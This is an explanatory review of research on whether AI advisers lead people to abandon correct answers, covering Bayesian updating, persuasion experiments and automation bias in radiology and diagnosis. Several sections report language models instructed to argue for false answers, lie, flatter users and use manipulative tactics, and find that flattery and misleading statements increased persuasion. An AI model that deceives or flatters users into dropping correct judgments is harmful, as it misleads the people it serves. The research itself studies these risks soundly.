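# Can conversational AI erode users' confidence in their own correct judgments?

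## What it means to lose confidence in a correct judgment

People often ask conversational AI systems such as ChatGPT about things on which they already have a view. Sometimes the person is right and the system is wrong. Psychologists study how people respond in that situation, and philosophers study how they should respond. Both groups were studying the same situation with human advisers long before chatbots existed.

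Suppose five friends split a $180 restaurant bill and agree on a 20% tip. One of them works out in her head that each owes about $43. To be safe, she asks the assistant on her phone, which gives $45. She is right, because the tip is $36, the total is $216, and a fifth of that is $43.20. The assistant's figure is what each would owe with a 25% tip. But the assistant is usually good at arithmetic and she has made mistakes before, so she starts to doubt her answer.

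She might change her answer to $45. She might stick to $43 but go from being 90% sure of it to 60% sure. Or she might come away from the evening with less faith in her ability with numbers, and not try next time. The first two changes concern a single question, while the third carries over to later ones because it is a loss of self-trust, meaning a person's general readiness to rely on their own perception, memory and reasoning.

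Changed answers are the easiest of these losses to count. The abandonment rate is the share of initially correct answers that people change to wrong ones after contact with the AI, and the repair rate is the share of initially wrong answers that they change to right ones. A drop in confidence is a little harder to measure. Confidence here means how likely a person thinks their own answer is to be right, and researchers usually ask for it as a percentage. It matters even when people keep their answer, because it affects what they do. For example, someone who is only 60% sure that they owe $43 may well pay $45 to avoid a fuss.

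Self-trust is the hardest to measure. Losing it is close to what philosophers call epistemic self-doubt, which the *Epistemic Self-Doubt* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as doubt about one's own ability to reach, for example, true beliefs. Using an AI does not always make people doubt themselves. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) reports a study in which 300 people planned events and a randomly chosen group of them received an AI's suggestions. Those who saw the suggestions ended up more confident in both themselves and the AI. However, the study measured their confidence about a task they had just finished, and the AI had not told anyone they were wrong.

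Confidence should match accuracy, so more of it is not always better. People are well calibrated if the answers they hold with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues first tried out their 30 two-option questions on 90 students, who got 47% right but were 64% confident on average. (The researchers wanted questions that people find hard, and on such questions a group can score below the 50% expected from guessing.) The students were overconfident on average. An assistant whose objections lowered their confidence to 47% on every question would have improved their average calibration, but it would also have made them less sure of every answer they had got right.

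Three related terms describe problems between a user and an AI system. Overreliance is accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a behaviour and distinguishes it from trust, which is an attitude. A programmer who distrusts an assistant can still paste in its faulty code to save time. One common cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. The woman with the bill would show automation bias if she accepted $45 without redoing the sum. If she redid the sum, got muddled and then accepted $45, she would still have overrelied, but for a different reason. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter users regardless of the facts. A sycophantic assistant seldom contradicts users, but its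 agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

### The judge-adviser experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design. A participant, the "judge", answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, then answers again. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies, most of them laboratory experiments, and describes this as the typical laboratory procedure. AI researchers adopted the design. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used it.

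In a trial from *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants read a profile of a person, make an either-or prediction about that person and rate their confidence from 1 to 7. They then read the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and predict and rate again. Jones and colleagues instead had participants exchange messages with a language model for up to five minutes between their first and second answers. Participants gave their confidence on a slider from 0% to 100%, which, unlike a seven-point scale, can be compared directly with how often they were right. The researchers set the model's accuracy by telling it which answer to argue for, so its accuracy in the experiment doesn't indicate how often an ordinary assistant is right.

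The first answer is what makes the design useful. Without it, nobody can tell a person whom the AI misled from one who would have been wrong anyway. With it, every disagreement on a two-option question falls into one of four outcomes, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out:

- The judge starts out right, the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer (correct self-reliance).
- She starts out right, the AI is wrong, and she changes (over-reliance, in a narrower sense than the general one).
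- She starts out wrong, the AI is right, and she changes (correct AI reliance).
- She starts out wrong, the AI is right, and she keeps her answer (incorrect self-reliance).

According to Kämmer and colleagues, people who have not made their own estimate end up closer to the adviser's than people who have. Writing down an answer seems to anchor people to it, so an experiment that asks for a first answer may understate how much an assistant sways someone who asks before thinking. Some people also change their minds on a second look without any advice, so a good experiment needs a comparison group that gets none. Researchers can also learn little about self-trust from a session that lasts minutes.

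### Why some loss of confidence is rational

How much the woman with the bill should lower her confidence depends on how accurate the assistant is. The calculation is simplest for a question with exactly two options. (The bill had more than two, since $43 and $45 could both have been wrong.) Suppose the assistant picks the right option with probability *a*, whichever option that is, and its errors are independent of the user's, so it is no more likely to be wrong on questions the user gets wrong.

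If the user is right, the assistant disagrees with her only by making an error, which has probability 1 − *a*. If she is wrong, it disagrees with her only by being right, which has probability *a*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, says to multiply the odds on her answer by the ratio of those two numbers:

odds after the disagreement = odds before × (1 − *a*) / *a*

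Odds here are the probability that she is right divided by the probability that she is wrong. Some cases:

- She is 80% sure, so her odds are 4 to 1. The assistant is right 70% of the time. The new odds are 4 × 0.3/0.7, or about 1.7 to 1, and her confidence should fall to 63%.
- She is 80% sure and the assistant is right 95% of the time. The odds are 4 × 0.05/0.95, about 0.21 to 1, and her confidence should fall to 17%. She should switch.
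- She is 95% sure, at odds of 19 to 1, and the assistant is also right 95% of the time. The odds come out even, at 50%.

In general, she should come to favour the assistant's option when its accuracy is higher than her confidence was.

Counting cases gives the same result. Suppose a well-calibrated user answers 1,000 questions at 80% confidence, getting 800 right and 200 wrong. The assistant that is right 95% of the time will contradict 40 of her right answers and 190 of her wrong ones. Those 230 disagreements look alike to her, and she is right in only 40 of them, or 17%. If she defers every time, she loses 40 correct answers, corrects 190 wrong ones, and finishes with 950 right. If she always deferred to the assistant that is right 70% of the time, she would lose 240 correct answers and correct only 140 wrong ones.

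So a correct user who defers to the assistant has not necessarily reasoned badly. Each of the 40 lost answers, looked at alone, is a case of someone abandoning the truth because of a machine, but all 40 came from a policy of following the assistant that left her better off overall. The losses mean little until someone compares them with the wrong answers the assistant corrected, in numbers of answers as well as rates. A user who was right on 990 of the 1,000 questions and always followed the same 95%-accurate assistant would lose about 50 correct answers and fix about 10 wrong ones.

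Experiments that measured both the help and the harm from AI advice support this. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams of people could consult two AI systems while answering questions. The AI misled them on 1.7% of the occasions when they were initially right, and they missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75% of trials. Participants overrode it on 30.5% of trials, and about two thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice. They followed correct advice or overrode wrong advice on about 64% of trials, whereas always accepting the advice would have been right on 75%. Richer displays of the AI's reasoning raised participants' scores only because they followed the AI more often, not because they got better at telling good advice from bad. AI advice can therefore correct more answers than it spoils even when users no longer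 distinguish between the two at all.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person who reasoned correctly should back down when someone contradicts her. Henry Sidgwick held that another person's denial of something he had affirmed "has a tendency to impair my confidence in its validity", at least where he had no more reason to suspect error in the other mind than in his own, as in the case of 95% against 95%. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, who quotes him, defends the opposite, "steadfast" view, on which how well each party weighed the evidence on this occasion is relevant to whom one should believe. If the woman did the sum properly and the assistant didn't, that difference counts in her favour, even though a bystander could not see it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* entry raises the same puzzle with a woman named Aisha, who has reached a sound conclusion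 but has reason to think that lack of oxygen is impairing her thinking. Under one norm she may have to believe the conclusion, and under another she may have to suspend judgment.

Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, thinks that neither side's answer should be a general rule, and applies one Bayesian model to two well-known examples. In David Christensen's, a diner works out a share of a restaurant bill and a friend gets a different answer, $45. Under the model, the diner should split the difference. In Jennifer Lackey's, a colleague says that 2 + 2 does not equal 4. Here the listener should hardly move, because the colleague can have almost no independent insight into something so simple. This seems the most useful position for thinking about AI, since how far to defer then depends on the particular assistant and subject. The disagreement over the bill can also be settled more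 easily, by redoing the sum on paper.

People don't follow Bayes' rule very closely. Under the rule, when an assistant that is right 70% of the time disagrees, a user who is 80% confident should lose 17 percentage points of confidence, and a user who is 95% confident should lose only 6. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) found something closer to the reverse. In the experiment, 377 Americans estimated how likely it was that people in photographs were over 21, then saw an AI's recommendation and could revise their estimates, which gave 60,252 pairs of before-and-after estimates. Participants with extreme beliefs moved the most when the AI contradicted them, and hardly at all when it agreed. If this carries over to conversation, the people surest of a correct answer lose the most confidence when an assistant disagrees.

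This seems to conflict with the finding, reported by Kämmer and colleagues from many studies, that confident people give advice less weight. The two may be compatible. Weight usually means the fraction of the distance a person moves toward the adviser, which averages about a third for numerical estimates. Someone who is 95% confident starts further from an adviser who disagrees than someone who is 60% confident, so they can move a smaller fraction of the distance and still lose more confidence.

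The formula also assumes that the user knows *a*, but users learn it slowly. As participants in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) watched an AI succeed and fail, they revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as Bayes' rule requires.

### Where the independence assumption fails

Multiplying odds treats the adviser's verdict as new evidence. *Updating on the Credences of Others* (Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues, 2016) defends a rule of this kind for combining two people's probabilities, and offers its basic form as a shortcut for people whose evidence is completely independent. Mulligan objects that hardly any two people have completely independent evidence. Two weather forecasters who disagree about tomorrow's rain, for example, are both looking at the same radar data. Similarly, a user may have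 picked up a popular misconception from the same websites that supplied an assistant's training text.

When the user and the assistant share errors, they disagree less often, and the more accurate of the two is more likely to be right when they do. In the earlier example, the user is right on 80% of questions and the assistant on 70%, so if their errors are independent, both are wrong on 6%. If common sources instead make both wrong on 15%, the user is right in 75% of disagreements, up from the 63% the formula gave. With the assistant that is right on 95% of questions, the user's chance of being right in a disagreement falls from 17% to 6% if both are wrong on 4% of questions.

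Repetition can also mislead users. An assistant that restates its objection four times has still given only one piece of evidence, and a second assistant trained on much the same text may add very little. Yet agreement between assistants is persuasive. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time when both systems gave the same wrong answer.

Independence also fails when the assistant can see what the user thinks. A sycophantic assistant might echo the user half the time and otherwise give its own answer, which is right 70% of the time. Its disagreement is as informative as an independent assistant's, because it disagrees only when its own answer differs from the user's, but its agreement is much less informative. A user who is 80% confident in her answer should become 90% confident if an equally accurate independent assistant agrees, but only 84% confident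 if the sycophantic one does.

Finally, *a* has to be the assistant's accuracy on questions like the one at hand. A system that is right about 95% of arithmetic problems may have no information about what the user saw this morning, so its accuracy in arithmetic is no reason to trust it there. In an extreme case, one condition of the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the model argued for the correct answer in half of the first four conversations and for the wrong one in the other half. With *a* at 50%, the factor (1 − *a*)/*a* is 1, so a user who knew this should not have changed her confidence on learning which side the model took. Only the model's arguments could give her a reason to change her mind.

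## Arguments that talk people out of correct answers

An assistant that disagrees with a user usually gives reasons, and it can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer. Jones and colleagues ran four experiments to find out how often such reasons succeed. Half of their 30 questions are about physics, and the rest are about probability, logic and general knowledge. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and participants must say whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9. (It was day 9, since one more doubling fills the jar.)

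Participants answered all 30 questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers assigned the model an answer to argue for, allowed it to lie, asked it to build rapport and forbade it to change sides. They described it to participants as "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

The first four conversations gave the model a track record. A "helpful" model argued for the correct answer in all four, an "unhelpful" one for the wrong answer in all four, and a "mixed" one for the correct answer in two. The main results come from the fifth conversation, in which the model always argued against the participant's answer.

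### How the experiments measure persuasion

Persuader success is the share of participants who chose the model's answer after the conversation. A second measure, confidence change, also captures smaller shifts. It is half the distance a participant moves on a scale from −100 (complete confidence in their original answer) to +100 (complete confidence in the model's). For example, a participant who starts out 95% confident in day 9 and ends up 60% confident in day 5, the model's answer, moves from −95 to +60 and scores 77.5. If she keeps day 9 but her confidence falls to 60%, she doesn't count toward persuader success, but her confidence change is 17.5.

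Some people would change their answer anyway, especially if they had been guessing. To allow for this, the researchers compare persuader success with a chance baseline:

chance of switching = (1 − *c*) / 2

Here *c* is the participant's first confidence rating, written as a fraction. The formula treats a rating of 0% as a pure guess, which the participant would switch half the time, and a rating of 95% as a 97.5% probability of being right, which means switching 2.5% of the time. Participants seem to have understood the slider in roughly this way. Their ratings for the answers they were least sure of averaged a little over 20%, which would make no sense as a probability of being right, because the likelier of two options has at least a 50% chance. If this reading is right, the students who first tried out the questions were even more overconfident than their ratings suggested.

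The baseline is an assumption, because the researchers had no comparison group that reconsidered its answers without advice.

### Losing the answer they were surest of

The third experiment is the most direct test of whether a model can talk people out of correct answers. The last topic for each of the 420 students was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence. Their confidence in these answers averaged 95%. The model always argued for the wrong answer, so persuader success here is the rate at which students abandoned their correct answers.

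Some students had a conversation, while others saw a one-line hint stating, without reasons, that the wrong option was correct. Conversation changed 42% of answers and the hint changed 17%, compared with a chance baseline of about 3%. Confidence changed by an average of 39 points with conversation and 20 with the hint.

Students who kept the right answer were also affected. Across both formats, 29% of students switched answers, confidence changed by an average of 29 points, and students ended up 81% confident, on average, in whichever answer they then held. These averages imply that students who kept the right answer ended up about 83% confident in it and those who switched ended up about 76% confident in the wrong one, so most of those who switched were not left in doubt.

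The researchers also varied whether students got ground-truth feedback, which here meant seeing the right answer after each conversation or hint. The abandonment rates were:

| Feedback and the model's earlier record | Conversation | One-line hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, helpful | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, unhelpful | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, helpful | 38% | 19% |
| No feedback, unhelpful | 48% | 16% |

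Without feedback, students could not tell a model that had been right four times from one that had been wrong four times; the difference between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. Students with feedback could tell them apart, but the highest rate in the table, 67%, was among those who had learned that their model was reliable.

Switching was reasonable for those students, even though their original answers were correct, because feedback on the four earlier questions had taught them about their own accuracy as well as the adviser's. The researchers had picked those questions so that each student had confidently got two right and two wrong. A student who paid attention would have learned that the adviser was right all four times, while her own confident answers were right half the time. A common rule of thumb for small samples adds one success and one failure, which puts the adviser's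 accuracy at 5/6, or 83%. If she started with even odds on her own answer, the formula in the previous section lowers them to 0.2 to 1, a 17% chance that she is right.

If she had taken her 95% rating at face value, she would have kept her answer, because odds of 39 to 1 fall only to about 8 to 1. Whether students should have given in therefore depends on how reliable their confidence was, and on these questions it wasn't very reliable. According to Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

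The 21% of students who followed the unhelpful model are harder to defend. When a question has only two options, disagreement from a reliably wrong adviser is evidence that the student is right, so it should have made students more confident. The 21% figure was not statistically clearly above the chance baseline, but only about 50 students were in that group, so this is weak evidence that the model had lost its influence over them.

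### What feedback does

In the first two experiments, the last topic was a question on which the student had little confidence, 21% on average in Experiment 1 and 23% in Experiment 2. All 123 students in Experiment 1 received feedback, and none of the 128 in Experiment 2 did. About half of the students had answered the question correctly, so the model argued for the truth about half the time. The chance baseline was about 40% in Experiment 1.

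With feedback, the helpful model persuaded 95% of students, the mixed model 80% and the unhelpful model 61%. Without feedback, the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%. People seem to start with high trust in the model and lose it only when they find out it was wrong.

These experiments also show harm that abandonment rates don't measure. In Experiment 1, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% to 76% over the conversation, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. The students had correctly judged that they were close to guessing, but after a conversation of about a minute, most of them no longer thought so.

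Noticing that an adviser makes mistakes is apparently not enough to stop people from following its advice. Students in Experiment 1 rated the unhelpful model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them had just taken its advice. In Experiment 2, nobody told students the answers, but they still rated the unhelpful model as wrong more often than the helpful one. They followed both equally often anyway.

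In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave participants puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot that the researchers had set up to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting one on others. In the third study, 238 of the 450 participants got feedback after every puzzle, plus 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted its correct answers slightly more often (92% vs. 88%), so they were better at telling good advice from bad.

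The study can't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of money. Participants who got both also did better on a puzzle they worked on without AI (64% against 42%), which suggests they were trying harder in general. Even so, they accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

Feedback this quick and clear is uncommon outside experiments. A programmer who runs an assistant's code may find out within seconds that it fails, but someone who takes its advice about a diet or a career may wait years for the outcome and still won't know how much the advice contributed to it. Feedback also has a drawback, as the 67% in the table shows. When people can confirm that an assistant is usually right, they come to trust it with good reason, which makes them more likely to follow it on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

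### When the truth has an advantage

Wrong answers might be harder to defend, because a person who is right can look for contradictions in the model's case, and the model must at some point say something false. Jones and colleagues tested this by pooling 677 conversations from their four experiments. In each conversation, the model disagreed with the participant, and its track record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. Models succeeded 81% of the time when they argued for the truth and 71% when they argued for a falsehood.

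Almost all of that advantage came from confident participants. A statistical model fitted to these conversations predicted that, among people who were 50% confident, persuasion would succeed with 82% of those who had the right answer and 83% of those who had the wrong one. Among people who were 90% confident, the figures were 60% and 77%, so the truth's advantage grew from about 1 percentage point to 17. This makes sense if people who are right and confident often know why they are right and can use that knowledge against a bad argument, while people who are right by luck have no such knowledge to use.

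The model's advantage when it was right also required a conversation. In the early rounds of Experiment 3, among students without feedback, the model won 81% of disagreements when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. One-line hints did no better for true answers (25%) than for false ones (32%). Having to explain some false positions exposes the error. For example, if a jar is half full on day 5 and its contents double every day, anyone arguing for a different answer has to explain why it isn't full on day 6.

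Although the models were told to defend their assigned answers, they conceded in 8% of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer and in only one of the 1,467 in which they argued for a right one. On the sourdough question, they conceded 54% of the time when arguing for day 5. If the pooled analysis leaves out concessions, the models' overall advantage for the truth shrinks from 10 points to 8 and falls just short of statistical significance, though the link with confidence remains.

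The models could answer these questions correctly when asked plainly, so whenever they argued for the truth, they were also arguing for the answer they would have given anyway. A sincerely mistaken assistant would also be arguing for its own answer, and the truth may then have a smaller advantage or none. Experiment 4 partly tests this with human advisers, who were about as persuasive when arguing for true answers they had first got wrong (57%) as for those they had got right (55%). This suggests that true answers have some advantage even when the person arguing for them did not initially believe them.

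Research on political persuasion is less encouraging. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness across the human and AI groups it compared, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. In the most persuasive conditions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them were inaccurate. The inaccurate claims seemed to add no persuasive force beyond raising the total number of claims. Long lists of claims impress people, who seem to do little to distinguish the true ones from the false. A debate between two models may help people reach the truth more than a single adviser does, because a model can win by exposing its opponent's false claims.

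### What persuasive conversations had in common

Experiment 4 compared GPT-5 with human advisers. The earlier experiments had used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had since retired. The researchers recruited 386 American adults online and had some of them advise the others. Everyone who received advice also got feedback. When adviser and participant disagreed in their first conversation, the model won 83% of the time and the humans 50%. In the last conversation, the model won 90% of the time if its earlier advice had been helpful and 55% if it had been mixed. Past advice made almost no difference for human advisers (51% and 45%).

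The human advisers were not experts, and they often had to defend answers they didn't believe. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the model's. They also invented facts to support true answers, such as that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. This may explain why people gave them so little credit for having been right before. The advisers did worst when defending a false answer that contradicted their own first answer, succeeding 26% of the time.

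To see what successful models did differently, the researchers had another model label 3,563 conversations from all four experiments for 14 features, after checking the labels against human ratings. Two features were associated with successful persuasion after accounting for the others. The odds that a participant was persuaded were 1.8 times as high when the model flattered them, for example by praising their reasoning, and 1.6 times as high when it made misleading statements. The second result is less certain because human raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading. Appeals to authority were associated with failure to persuade when the researchers analyzed each feature separately.

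Flattery might be a result of success, because a model may praise a participant who has just agreed with it. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the model's opening message and adjusted for how the participant had begun. When that message contained flattery, the odds of success were 2.5 times as high. This makes it more plausible that flattery helps, but only an experiment that randomly assigned flattery could confirm it. Flattery can't be essential, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive even though it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

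Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability got more questions right but were not detectably harder to persuade. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. In Shaw and Nave's first study, such people were also less likely to end up with a wrong answer when the chatbot was faulty.

### Paid persuaders

None of the participants in these four experiments earned anything extra for being right, so they may not have cared much. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people on both sides. In their main study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two options per question and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money for each successful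 persuasion. For each question, chance decided whether the persuader had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers' accuracy was:

| | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised that by 12.2 percentage points when it told the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it didn't, while the humans changed it by 7.8 points in each case. In a follow-up study, another model, DeepSeek v3, raised accuracy by 8.3 points when it told the truth and lowered it by 17.5 when it didn't.

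The main results compare different groups of people, so they don't show directly who gave up a correct answer, but they do set a minimum for how many correct answers were lost. Out of every 100 answers, about 70 would have been right without help, and only 55 were right with deceptive arguments from Claude, so at least 15 of the 70, or about a fifth, must have been lost. By the same reasoning, truthful arguments must have corrected at least 12 of the 30 answers that would have been wrong, or about two fifths.

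These figures also suggest that an adviser like Claude would have to be right roughly 55% of the time for quiz takers to do as well as they did alone, assuming its arguments worked equally well whatever its overall accuracy. A more accurate adviser would raise their scores overall, though they would still lose some correct answers. The break-even point is lower than the quiz takers' own accuracy of 70% because they didn't follow every argument.

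Liu and colleagues also found signs that people learn to resist. Over the ten questions, Claude's success rate when arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success rate with right answers hardly changed. After a quiz taker held on to a correct answer with at least 80% confidence against Claude's arguments, the rate at which they went along with Claude dropped from 73% to 61%. There was no similar drop with human persuaders, which counts against the idea that these quiz takers were simply stubborn.

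In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, by contrast, students without feedback resisted some of the unhelpful model's false claims but still trusted it just as much on the last question. The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference. People who can answer 70% of questions unaided will sometimes be sure the model is wrong, even without feedback. The students had fewer chances to notice its errors because they got only about half of their questions right.

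Confident language may be part of what makes models persuasive. Claude used words such as "completely" and "absolutely" more than the human persuaders, and persuaders who used more of them were more successful. But this analysis was exploratory, and DeepSeek used such words even more often yet persuaded fewer people.

### From instructed persuasion to ordinary assistants

All of these results show what models can do when told to persuade, but they don't measure how often an assistant talks users out of correct answers by default. Several features of the experiments probably raised the numbers.

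The questions were hard, and it is sensible for people who are often wrong about hard questions to defer to a fluent adviser. Most people also have no stake in being right about these topics, unlike politics or their own health. In the last conversation, the model opposed every participant, which leaves more room for confidence to change than if it had sometimes agreed. In the first four conversations, where the model agreed with participants half the time, the average confidence change among students who received no feedback was 23 points, closer to the 5 to 15 points typical of other studies of AI persuasion.

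The first three experiments drew on psychology undergraduates at one American university, and most participants overall were students. This matters less because the older adults in Experiment 4 were at least as easy to persuade, and the paid quiz takers also abandoned many correct answers. Nobody has tested how older adults respond without feedback, which is the more common situation in ordinary life. None of these studies checked whether people still believed the wrong answer a week later.

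The instruction to persuade is the biggest difference from ordinary use. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) varied how the model was told to persuade, in experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. For some participants, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. For others, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. The researchers counted the tactics in the policy conversations and found them in 30.3% of the model's replies in the first group and 8.8% in the second.

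The model told to manipulate people reversed more opinions on supplements than the version without that instruction. On policies and investments, the two versions were about equally persuasive, and both were more persuasive than a set of written cards. This suggests that a model can be persuasive without being told to lie or manipulate. But both versions had a side to argue for, which an ordinary assistant usually lacks, and the topics had no correct answer for people to abandon.

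Assistants without such a goal still argue, in a loose sense. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) examined five models' replies to simulated users seeking information or advice, and found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. The most common was an appeal to logic, in 69% of them. By comparison, 63% of popular Reddit comments on the same topics contained at least one technique. The list of techniques is broad enough to include encouragement and the use of evidence, so a good explanation of a correct answer would count. Because the users were simulated, the study could not measure whether anyone changed their mind. It does suggest that an assistant will usually give reasons for its answer even when the answer is wrong.

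The first study by Shaw and Nave comes closer to that situation. The researchers instructed their chatbot to give certain wrong answers with a short explanation. They did not instruct it to persuade participants, who could ignore it. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles where it was set to be right and 31.5% of those where it was set to be wrong. When people consulted it and got a wrong answer, they adopted that answer about 80% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

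So a wrong answer with a brief explanation can cause much of the harm that deliberate persuasion does, at least on puzzles where people already find the error tempting. How many correct answers people abandon in everyday use will also depend on how often assistants are wrong when their users are right.

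## Correct diagnoses contradicted by an AI

Doctors and pilots worked with automated advice long before chatbots existed. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it with software that helps clinicians make decisions, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). One explanation is limited attention. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They concluded that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot else to think about.

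Automation bias can lead to errors of commission and errors of omission. A radiologist makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong prompt, for example by calling a healthy woman back for tests because the software marked a harmless shadow. She makes an error of omission when she misses something because the software didn't flag it, such as a tumor she would have noticed if she had searched the whole image herself. Errors of commission can overturn a correct judgment she has already made, while errors of omission more often stop her from forming one, which makes them harder to detect by comparing her answers before and after advice.

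*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* describes research in which physicians were more likely to accept the software's correct suggestions than to reject its incorrect ones. This is what one would expect if physicians tend to accept whatever the software suggests.

### Radiologists given wrong categories

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign a BI-RADS category to each of 50 mammograms. BI-RADS is a standard system for classifying breast images. Its categories are not diagnoses, but doctors use them to decide what to do next. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

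The radiologists chose the correct category this often:

| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even the very experienced radiologists, who had practiced for more than 15 years on average, did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong.

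The 60-percentage-point difference in the first row is between inexperienced radiologists' accuracy with correct suggestions and their accuracy with wrong ones. Correct suggestions probably helped, so wrong suggestions probably lowered accuracy by less than 60 points. If these radiologists would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly on their own, for example, wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 40 points and correct ones raised it by about 20. Nobody can calculate the abandonment rate without their unaided ratings.

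The table does show that inexperienced radiologists were poor at telling good suggestions from bad. The suggestions were right for 28 of the last 40 mammograms, so anyone who copied all of them would have scored 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced group would score about 62% and the very experienced group about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists departed from a fifth of the correct suggestions and seldom found the right category when the suggestion was wrong.

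AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* reports that they were also less confident in their own ratings than the other groups and more likely to go along with a suggested category that was too high. The accuracy figures shouldn't be taken as estimates for real clinics, because the researchers made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and the 10 correct ones at the start gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

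A smaller experiment comes closer to counting lost correct judgments, because radiologists read the same images with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery wall. In some scans, the AI raised a false alarm by marking a harmless variation in an artery. Without the AI, inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. With the false alarm, they did so in 7, so they gave up at least 12 of their 19 correct readings. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

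Readers rated their suspicion on a scale where 1 meant unremarkable. Some of those 12 readings may therefore have moved only from "nothing there" to "probably nothing there", which is more a loss of confidence than a change of diagnosis. Even so, it could lead to another scan for a healthy patient.

### Physicians who had trained to use AI

The radiologists in these experiments see a category or a mark on an image. A chatbot also gives an explanation, which doctors can learn to read critically. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors with that kind of training would still follow bad advice.

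The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual references. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

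Three other physicians scored the reasoning, including the diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group an answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a gap of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating physicians' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted gap of 18.3 points.

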